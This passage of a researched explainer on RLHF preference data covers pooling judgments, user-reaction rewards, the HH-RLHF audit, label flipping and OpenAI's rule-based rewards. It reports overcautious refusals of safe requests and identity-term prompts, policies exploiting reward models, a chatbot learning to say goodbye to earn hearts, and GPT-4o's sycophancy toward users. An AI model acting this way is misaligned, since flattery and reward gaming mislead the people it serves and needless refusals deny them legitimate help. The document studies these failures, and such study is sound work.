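They responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 followed it, but their results show version 14 at 68.1% on user conversations, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. In this table, the gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for the others, but one failure is very little evidence for either rule.

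### Whether to pool, sample or replace old batches

Meta pooled all its judgments but didn't publish a comparison with the alternatives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, makes this comparison in a simulation. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human rater and picked the better response. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, trained the language model against it, and used the larger reward model to measure whether the language model had improved.

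They tried three ways of using the accumulated judgments. By the fourth round, replacing old data meant training on the 1,000 newest pairs. Sampling also used 1,000 pairs, but drew them equally from all four rounds, so only about 250 were new. Pooling used all 4,000.

Pooling worked best, especially when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. All three methods beat a single round of feedback, which led to a collapse in the policy's true score if training continued long enough. Under every method, the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent after four rounds.

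In this experiment, an old judgment was worth about as much as a new one, provided that some of the data was new. Sampling did slightly better than replacing with the same amount of data, even though about three-quarters of its pairs were old. The success of pooling doesn't show that old judgments are as good as new ones, because pooling also used four times as much data. Collecting 4,000 new judgments in the last round might have worked better than pooling, at four times the cost of that round's labels.

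This finding is limited because the simulated rater's preferences never changed, so every old label was still correct. If a rule had changed just before the fourth round, the three older batches would have outweighed the new one. The experiment supports pooling when the outputs have changed, but it did not test pooling when preferences have changed.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi got the most reliable results when they kept the old judgments but went back to the original policy at the start of each round and trained it against the new reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from habits they had picked up by exploiting an earlier reward model.

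A larger simulation shows how much new judgments can add. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices by a simulated rater. Training only on responses from the starting model took more than 200,000 choices to match the performance that the best alternative reached with fewer than 20,000. That alternative updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. It also showed the rater the pairs of responses on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, so fresher data accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. But two simpler methods that didn't select pairs this way also did much better than training on the starting model's responses. One collected judgments in rounds of 25,600 and pooled them all, much as Meta did.

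New rounds can't correct every problem, because raters can only compare the responses that the current policy produces. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the policy shapes the data used to train its next reward model. If nearly every response now opens with a compliment, a choice between two of them can't show whether raters like compliments, just as early Pong clips without a winning shot couldn't show how much raters valued winning.

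*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. After a round of training, almost all of the policy's responses had an unwanted trait that the original preference data had favored. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, added the results to the old data and trained again. Over several rounds the trait spread less, but only because the new comparisons diluted the old ones, so that a smaller share of the pairs had the trait only in the chosen response. The policy's overall win rate also improved less. To teach a reward model to penalize the trait, a developer needs to show raters responses without it, perhaps from an older model.

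### Hearts and thumbs as training rewards

Paying raters to judge each new version is expensive, while users leave reactions for free. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train on the heart emojis that people add to messages from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but they built a dataset of a million messages in which a tenth had one. They then trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, counting every message without one as a negative example, although most users never react to anything.

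The predictor was very good at comparing chatbots. Han and colleagues averaged its scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten chatbot versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received in A/B tests. A predictor can do this even if it is unreliable on individual messages, because many of its errors cancel out in the average.

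Training a chatbot on the predictions was another matter. Han and colleagues combined them with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested two weights:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the higher weight, it sometimes did so at every turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. A heart on a farewell probably meant "thanks, that was nice", but using it as a training reward encouraged the chatbot to end conversations.

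The team behind Meta's social characters found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Nie and colleagues list four:

- Users skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on these reactions prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common.
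- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can score well by recognizing the activity without judging the response.
- A user who is already happy with the conversation may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, so the model pays too much attention to the mood of earlier messages.

Newly collected thumbs-ups have these problems too, because the user is reacting to a conversation and the developer is using the reaction to grade a single response. Collecting more of them therefore won't help. Asking raters to compare two replies to the same message removes at least the differences between activities and moods. Meta decided not to use these reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. It used predictions of thumbs-up reactions, and of whether the user would continue the conversation, only as additional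 scores when selecting good responses for its training data.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

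OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change was the use of user reactions, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the problem because they can favor agreeable responses. Others involved memory and newer training data. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the user reactions, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy they caused. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

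OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they could easily have the same bias as the reward. Han and colleagues' A/B test had the same weakness, since it recorded a 28% rise in hearts for the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

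Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded positively. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

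## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset: comparisons reused in other people's models

Meta kept paying for new judgments of each version of its chatbot, but many developers download judgments that another company collected for its own models. One popular set is the helpful and harmless dataset, or HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic gathered to train an early assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audits the public release and counts more than 200 models trained on it.

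### What Anthropic asked its raters

Raters chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the one they picked, so each conversation produced several comparisons, typically about four. For the helpful part of the dataset, raters asked for advice or for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply.

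Anthropic then trained its preference model (its name for a reward model) to score the other reply higher, so the "chosen" response in the harmless part is the one the rater passed over. The model's earlier replies in these conversations are also ones that raters had picked for being worse. Anthropic designed the task this way so that raters could fully exploit a model's weaknesses, which suited its other research on harm. In early versions, raters had to try to provoke harmful replies but pick the less harmful one, and some got confused and made mistakes.

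Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let raters use their own intuitions. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. It selected raters for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with other people's judgments. When its researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the raters 63% of the time, though they suspected this sample was harder than most. Raters could also say how strong a preference was, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

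### New rounds for the helpful part only

Three kinds of model wrote the replies, all of them mostly with 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A first model, before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a preference model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

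In the weekly rounds, Anthropic pooled its old and new comparisons and retrained, much as Meta later did. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on the same number of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000. One learned only from comparisons of the first model's replies, and the other from an even mix of all three sources. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix. This is better evidence for fresh data than the simulations of pooling and sampling, because people provided the labels and judged the results. But Bai and colleagues warn that their raters probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant.

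The weekly rounds collected no red-teaming data, and about 95% of the red-teaming comparisons involve replies from the first model, which had never learned from human preferences. As a result, many of the assistants Bai and colleagues trained earlier in the project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and because raters had steered each conversation toward the worse reply, the data contained few examples of anything better than a refusal. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Data that showed what not to do gave little guidance on how to respond this way.

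Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and it recommended that other developers have raters pick the better reply. For *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), it trained its starting models on human feedback about helpfulness only, and used human harmlessness labels just to train models for comparison. The public file still contained the original comparisons.

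Other researchers used that file for many purposes. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the paper by Bai and colleagues. Fewer than half were about safety, and most treated the data as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually describing it as an unavoidable result of making models safer. Bai and colleagues had attributed part of the trade-off to how they collected the data.

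### What the chosen "harmless" responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmless part to work out a set of categories, then labeled a random 4,200, a tenth of the total. They looked only at the version marked as chosen:

| Category | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
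| Unhelpful | The model misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or writes nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The model answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

In one comparison, a user asked for a list of perverse words, and the chosen reply was the placeholder text "<one of the words from the list>". It was harmless only because the model had failed to answer. Some prompts weren't dangerous. One rater asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

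With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is under two percentage points. The judgments are less certain, because Chehbouni and colleagues made them themselves and labeled most conversations only once. A second reader from the team labeled 400 of the conversations again, with a kappa of 0.50, which at these proportions means that the two labels matched about 70% of the time. The totals hardly changed (184 and 183 unhelpful, for instance), so the percentages are more reliable than the label on any one conversation. This check can't reveal a bias that the whole team shares, however. The team also labeled whole conversations, not just final replies. If they counted harm in earlier turns, which raters had steered toward harm, the harmful share of the final replies could be lower than 43.7%.

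### How "less harmful" becomes "harmless"

One conversation in the dataset begins with a user who says he is a detective and asks whom he could frame for a murder. He then suggests a homeless man who is in jail for being drunk in public. One reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing too. The other expresses surprise that he is in jail and asks, "Don't you have any homeless friends you can choose from?" The label changes its meaning in three steps:

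1. A rater picks the first reply as more harmful. This is a reasonable judgment, and it implies nothing about whether the second is acceptable.
2. The public file lists the second reply as "chosen" in a dataset called harmless.
3. A developer drops the rejected reply and trains a model to imitate the chosen one.

At the third step, the developer treats the comparison as an endorsement, although nobody has changed the label and the rater would presumably still stand by it.

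Imitating chosen responses is a common first stage of training, called supervised fine-tuning. Its loss for one example is

$$-\log \pi(\text{chosen})$$

which contains no rejected response. Averaged over many conversations, this loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of reply as often as the data does. If the audit's percentages hold for the final replies, a perfect imitator of the harmless part would give an acceptable reply to about one red-teaming conversation in eight and a harmful reply to more than four in ten.

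Researchers also use chosen responses as a standard to beat. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on the chosen responses from Anthropic's first model. It then trained Gemma further and used a reward model to judge how often Gemma's replies beat the chosen responses in the test set. This comparison can still rank training methods, but a reply that beats placeholder text may not be good.

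### When a relative label is enough

Defenders of the dataset can reply that preference training does not require the chosen response to be good. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of −2 and −3 fit the detective pair as well as 2 and 1. If other pairs teach the reward model to score a refusal above both replies, the detective pair does no harm and helps the model rank the bad options.

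There is good experimental support for this. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, and kept only pairs whose responses came from models weaker than the ones they wanted to train. They then trained each model in two ways, by imitating the chosen responses or by applying DPO to the pairs. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

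| Model | Before training | Imitating chosen responses | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The same chosen responses made the models worse as examples and slightly better as halves of a comparison. Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the correct behavior is a direction, θ\*, and each source of responses points partly toward it or away from it. Suppose the chosen source has an alignment (the cosine of the angle) of −0.1 with θ\* and the rejected source −0.3. Both point the wrong way, but their difference has a positive component along θ\*:

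$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = -0.1 - (-0.3) = 0.2$$

Training on the difference can therefore help, as long as the other errors in the two sources don't drown out this signal.

The argument has limits, because pairwise training tends to carry a difference further than any example in the data. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it averaged 81 and made nearly every word a heading. This effect is useful if the developer wants to increase the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In the harmless part of Anthropic's data, the difference is often that the model misunderstood the request in one reply and answered it in the other.

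The quality of the responses still matters. Geng and colleagues got smaller gains when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Training on two datasets in which both responses came from much stronger models made performance worse, possibly because it also made good responses less likely. The study's main tests measured general ability and didn't use Anthropic's data.

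The reply therefore works for a reward model or for DPO when other pairs show what a good response looks like. Anthropic's data is weak on this point, as Bai and colleagues said. The reply doesn't work for supervised fine-tuning or for using chosen responses as a benchmark. Many developers use the same file for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, following Rafailov and colleagues, who fine-tuned on the chosen responses before applying DPO.

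### What models learned from it

Chehbouni and colleagues also reused the dataset. They trained one model on the helpful part alone (118,263 pairs), one on the full dataset (160,800), and one on a filtered version (154,076) that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then gave each model prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows how often each model refused.

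| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
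| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmless data clearly had some of its intended effect. In a separate test, GPT-2 continued toxic text 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% with helpful data alone to 16% with the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

But many of these "refusals" were expressions of confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 trained on the full data. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data produced an apology, a statement that it didn't understand and a request to rephrase, whereas Pythia trained on only the helpful data attempted an answer. The full data had apparently taught the models to imitate the failures that make up 44.5% of the chosen harmless responses.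 Supervised fine-tuning alone could have caused this, and so could DPO, which rewards a confused reply that was chosen over a harmful one, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Refusals also depended on which group a question was about. Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about demographic groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% for "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The terms "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. A model could easily learn to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request. This can happen even if every comparison is correct, because the association comes from which prompts the raters chose to write.

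Models trained on the filtered data refused less often for almost every identity term, which supports this explanation. But the filter may have removed a larger share of the harmless part than of the helpful part, and GPT-2 also became less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Removing the same number of harmless pairs at random would have shown how much of the change was due to the identity terms.

All three models were small and old. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because they had not had extensive safety training, which made it possible to trace any refusals to Anthropic's data. A current model has already been trained on many other examples of good refusals and would probably confuse politeness with incomprehension less often. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were much better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. The refusal rates are evidence of how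 training on this dataset can affect a model, but they are poor estimates of how the 200 other models behave.

### The same responses under two kinds of question

If comparisons lose information about absolute quality, a developer could ask people to rate each response separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried both methods on 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half helpful and half harmless. They recruited 33 computer science graduate students, who rated single responses from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the researchers purposely didn't define. On a separate occasion, the students saw the two responses together and chose one or neither. Each item had the same two judges in both formats.

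Neither format was clearly more reliable. Two students made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared responses directly, and 54% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the choice from the students' separate ratings. This only weakly supports the common belief that comparisons are easier to agree on.

Students' answers also depended on the format. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed when asked the same question. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the student preferred one response when choosing directly and the other when rating.

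Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but they never repeated either format, so people's ordinary inconsistency could produce much of the mismatch. Repeating the direct comparisons in a third session would have separated the two explanations. Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared their new labels only with each other, so their study doesn't show how well Anthropic's original labels have held up.

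Their results make it harder to clean a dataset by deleting ambiguous items, because a list of such items made with one question format may be of little use for another. The items on which students disagreed most in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Flipping doubtful labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), mainly at Fudan University, tried to correct the labels without asking people to judge the responses again. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each on a different random ordering of it. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model, then averaged the ten differences and called the result the preference strength.

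A pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provided it had a strength of 9.16. A pair in which both responses asked similar questions about what kind of running the user wanted to do had a strength of 0.0027. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the reward models on average scored the rejected response higher, even after training on the opposite label.

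Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the original ones for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is the best evidence that many low-strength labels are mistakes, although GPT-4 may have some of the same biases as the reward models.

They also trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels made them do better. This improvement is to be expected. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the loss from −log σ(*r*_c − *r*_r) to −log σ(*r*_r − *r*_c), so a model that reverses the sign of every score fits the new labels exactly as well as the old model fitted the old ones. If the old model was right 40% of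 the time, the reversed model is right 60% of the time. The informative result is that these labels contradict most of the others, and that was already clear before they were flipped.

Whether flipping improves the full reward model depends on which labels are used to test it. Reward models trained without flipping matched the original validation labels better, which Wang and colleagues interpret as overfitting to noise. Those trained with flipping did better overall across the original labels, GPT-4's labels and the pairs on which both agreed. Chatbots trained against the corrected reward models also gave clearly less harmful and somewhat more helpful responses, though GPT-4 was again the judge.

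They also tried a gentler correction called label smoothing. It treats a doubtful label as probably right, with a small probability α of being wrong:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) develops a related idea by estimating a separate probability of reversal for each pair. The estimate uses features such as the two responses' lengths and how confidently the model in training tells them apart.

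All these methods treat disagreement with the majority pattern as a sign of error, but it can have other causes. A rater may have an unusual but settled preference, or may be applying a new rule when most of the labels follow an older one. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict so strongly that Bai and colleagues' preference models, when trained mainly on one, did much worse than chance on the other. Some pairs may have low strength only because they test whichever of the two the reward models learned less well.

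Flipping can't repair the detective pair either, because both orders put a reply that helps to frame an innocent man in the "chosen" column. The pair needs an absolute label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", as well as the relative one. The BeaverTails dataset, which Chehbouni and colleagues examined for comparison, has both, because raters marked each response as safe or unsafe before ranking the two. About 45% of its preferred responses are unsafe, similar to the harmful share in Anthropic's data, but a developer who wants examples to imitate can use the safety labels to filter them out.

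## OpenAI's safety labels: what happens when the rules change after labelling

Anthropic never defined "harmful" for its raters, so it had no written definition to revise. OpenAI has detailed rules about which requests its chatbots should refuse and how they should word a refusal, and it sometimes changes these rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how such changes affect human labels and presents a method that needs fewer labels and is easier to adjust when the rules change.

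### How safety labels become outdated

A company may revise its safety guidelines because a new model can do more or people have started using its chatbots differently. Labels that were correct under the old guidelines can then contradict the new ones. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that a rule change may mean collecting new data. This is concept drift, but it is unusually easy to detect because the company knows when it changed the guidelines.

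Labels can also be wrong because the instructions leave something out. In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters ranked responses to messages about self-harm, and some favored responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. No rule had changed since the labeling. The instructions didn't cover where users live, so these raters made an assumption, and asking them again under the same instructions would probably have produced the same answer. The raters weren't the only possible source of the mistake, since a model that OpenAI trained without any safety labels also answered a question about suicide with a US number.

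Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of the raters' labels, which led to new instructions when the old ones proved unclear. New instructions apply only to future labels, so OpenAI may have to discard existing labels or collect them again.

### A score built from yes-or-no questions

The alternative is a rule-based reward, which scores a response by checking it against written rules. It works as follows:

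1. Researchers decide which requests are unsafe and what the chatbot should do about each kind. A request for malware gets a "hard refusal", which is a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A message about suicide gets a "soft refusal", which also acknowledges the user's feelings. The chatbot should answer safe requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful post.
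2. They break the desired behavior into 21 propositions, each of which is either true or false of a response. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language".
3. A language model called the grader reads a response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers labeled 518 responses by hand. The largest grader matched these labels 94% of the time on average, but only 83% of the time on whether a response fully complied with the request.
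4. Rules state which combinations of propositions are better. In a hard refusal, for instance, an apology is required and judgmental language is unacceptable.
5. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model writes four responses of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with forbidden content. A small linear model learns how much weight to give each proposition so that better responses score higher. This takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response would probably be enough.
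6. During reinforcement learning, the system adds the rule-based score to the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

The total reward is therefore

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where each *φ* is usually the grader's probability for one proposition and *w* is its weight. (A few of the *φ* terms are probabilities for whole categories, such as "ideal".) For each pair of responses, the fitting step minimizes

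$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a plain refusal 1.0 and a scolding one 1.4. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the first and 0.95 for the second. With a weight of −2 on that proposition, the totals become 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and 1.4 − 1.9 = −0.5. The plain refusal's total is now 1.4 higher, so the loss is zero.

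The 518 hand labels mostly describe responses rather than judge them, so they are more likely to stay accurate when the rules change. If OpenAI stopped wanting apologies, the label "contains a short apology" would still be true of a response, but a rating of 7 out of 7 for that response would be out of date. To apply the new policy, OpenAI's researchers could edit the rule, rank the generated responses again and refit the weights. They would need new hand labels only if the meaning of a proposition changed, as the meaning of "contains disallowed content" would if OpenAI banned a new kind of content.

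OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 and can update them without extensive retraining. This is true of the reward itself, but a chatbot that has already learned from the old reward still needs another round of training.

### Comparison with human labels

For a baseline, Mu and colleagues used raters who knew the rules and had been labeling similar prompts for months. The raters scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the finished models' responses without knowing which model had written them:

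| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it counts a wrongly refused request as about as bad as an unsafe response. The rule-based reward clearly beats human labels on F1, but its lead over no safety training is within the margin of error. A developer who cares more about preventing unsafe responses could reasonably prefer the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 0.2% of responses from the model trained on human labels, 4% from the rule-based model and 31% from the model without safety training.

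The human labels in this test were new, so a rule change did not cause their poor F1. One problem was coverage, as only a third of the safe requests in the training data came with an example of a refusal that raters had scored low. As a result, the first model OpenAI trained on the labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues fixed the worst of this by inserting refusals from a list of about 50.

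The researchers also trained smaller models, some of them on labels from an earlier safety dataset that they call outdated. The next table adds style, measured as the share of responses to clearly unsafe requests that follow every detail of the current rules for a hard refusal.

| Human safety labels | Rule-based reward | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| Current | No | 85.7 | 93.8% |
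| Outdated | No | 87.7 | 0.0% |
| None | Yes | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Current | Yes | 93.9 | 83.5% |
| Outdated | Yes | 94.2 | 75.2% |

The outdated labels look as good as the current ones on F1, but the model trained on the outdated labels never produced an ideal refusal. It had apparently learned to refuse, but not in the style the current rules require. Mu and colleagues don't describe how the rules had changed, so readers can't match particular failures to particular revisions.

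Adding the rule-based reward brought ideal refusals up to 75.2%, even though the outdated labels stayed in the training data. OpenAI didn't have to find and delete them. But the model with no human safety labels did just as well, which suggests that the outdated labels were no longer contributing much. (The comparison isn't exact, because that model also learned from ideal responses generated by a language model.)

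These scores come from an automated evaluation that uses the same propositions as the reward. If the grader misclassifies some flawed refusals as ideal, a model trained to score well with it will get credit for them. The evaluation used new prompts, but that doesn't remove this problem.

### Sorting old labels after a rule change

A rule change rarely affects every label. Suppose a company makes three changes to its guidelines. Refusals must now be short and must not cite company rules, the chatbot should classify hateful posts when asked (it used to refuse), and a hotline number no longer counts in a response's favor. The judgments in this table are invented, but the rules resemble those in the paper:

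| Stored judgment | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal beats working malware | Survives | Both versions forbid the malware |
| A clear summary of a crime report beats a muddled one | Survives | The changes don't affect it |
| A long refusal that cites company rules beats a short one | Reverses | The new rules ask for the short one |
| A refusal to classify a hateful post beats a correct classification | Reverses | The chatbot should now answer |
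| A reply to a suicidal user that gives a hotline number beats one that doesn't | Undecided | The rater may have liked the number or the warmer wording |
| A short refusal gets 5 out of 7 | Undecided | The score doesn't show whether it cites company rules |

Mu and colleagues give a simplified scoring rule that illustrates what is missing in the last case. A refusal starts at 7 and loses a point for each fault, so a score of 5 means two faults. Citing company rules is now also a fault, so a refusal that scored 5 should drop to 4 if it cites them and stay at 5 if it doesn't. The old score doesn't record whether it cites them.

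If the company has kept the responses, a grader could settle many of these cases. It can check whether a refusal cites company rules, and the new rules then determine which response is better. But when two replies differed in several ways, it can't tell why a rater preferred one overall. A short written reason, like those NVIDIA collected, might explain the choice. Otherwise, someone has to judge the pair again.

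All this assumes the company knows which version of the guidelines each rater followed. Meta largely avoided the problem by keeping its guidelines nearly constant, which is harder to do with safety rules.

### Rules that a model reads at the time of use

A company can also avoid training its current rules into a model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, released in October 2025, that anyone can download. A developer supplies a written policy along with a message or conversation, and the model decides whether the content violates the policy and explains its reasoning. An ordinary safety classifier learns its rules indirectly from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the rules means retraining it. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can change the rules by editing the written policy.

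OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and says it can update the policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches new models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches.

It isn't always more accurate, either. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. In one internal test, a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models did so for 46.3% and 43.6% of texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. The test is strict because errors add up across policies. If there were five, a model that was right about each one 86%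 of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

Another OpenAI test suggests that labels can still be useful after the rules change. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss-safeguard models on a public set of moderation labels from 2022, using its current internal policies but adapting one to account for changes since then. Each model had an F1 of 82.9%. A label that is wrong under today's rule can still be used to test whether a model follows written instructions, provided the label was right under the rule its rater followed and the developer has kept that rule's wording.

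Anthropic took a different approach with the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The previous version was a list of principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants. Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. After a revision, Anthropic could have a model produce new rankings without asking people to relabel the old pairs, but the revision would affect Claude's trained behavior only after further training.

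Explanations also make it harder to tell which old labels a revision has overturned. A grader can check whether a refusal is short, but it's less clear how to check whether a response serves a person's deeper interests. Still, judgment can handle cases that a rule's writers didn't foresee. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule to "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They worry that a model trained to follow it even when it doesn't help the user could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Mu and colleagues tested rules that did require soft refusals to encourage professional help, but only in conversations about self-harm, where that advice is much easier to defend.

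### People revise their criteria while grading

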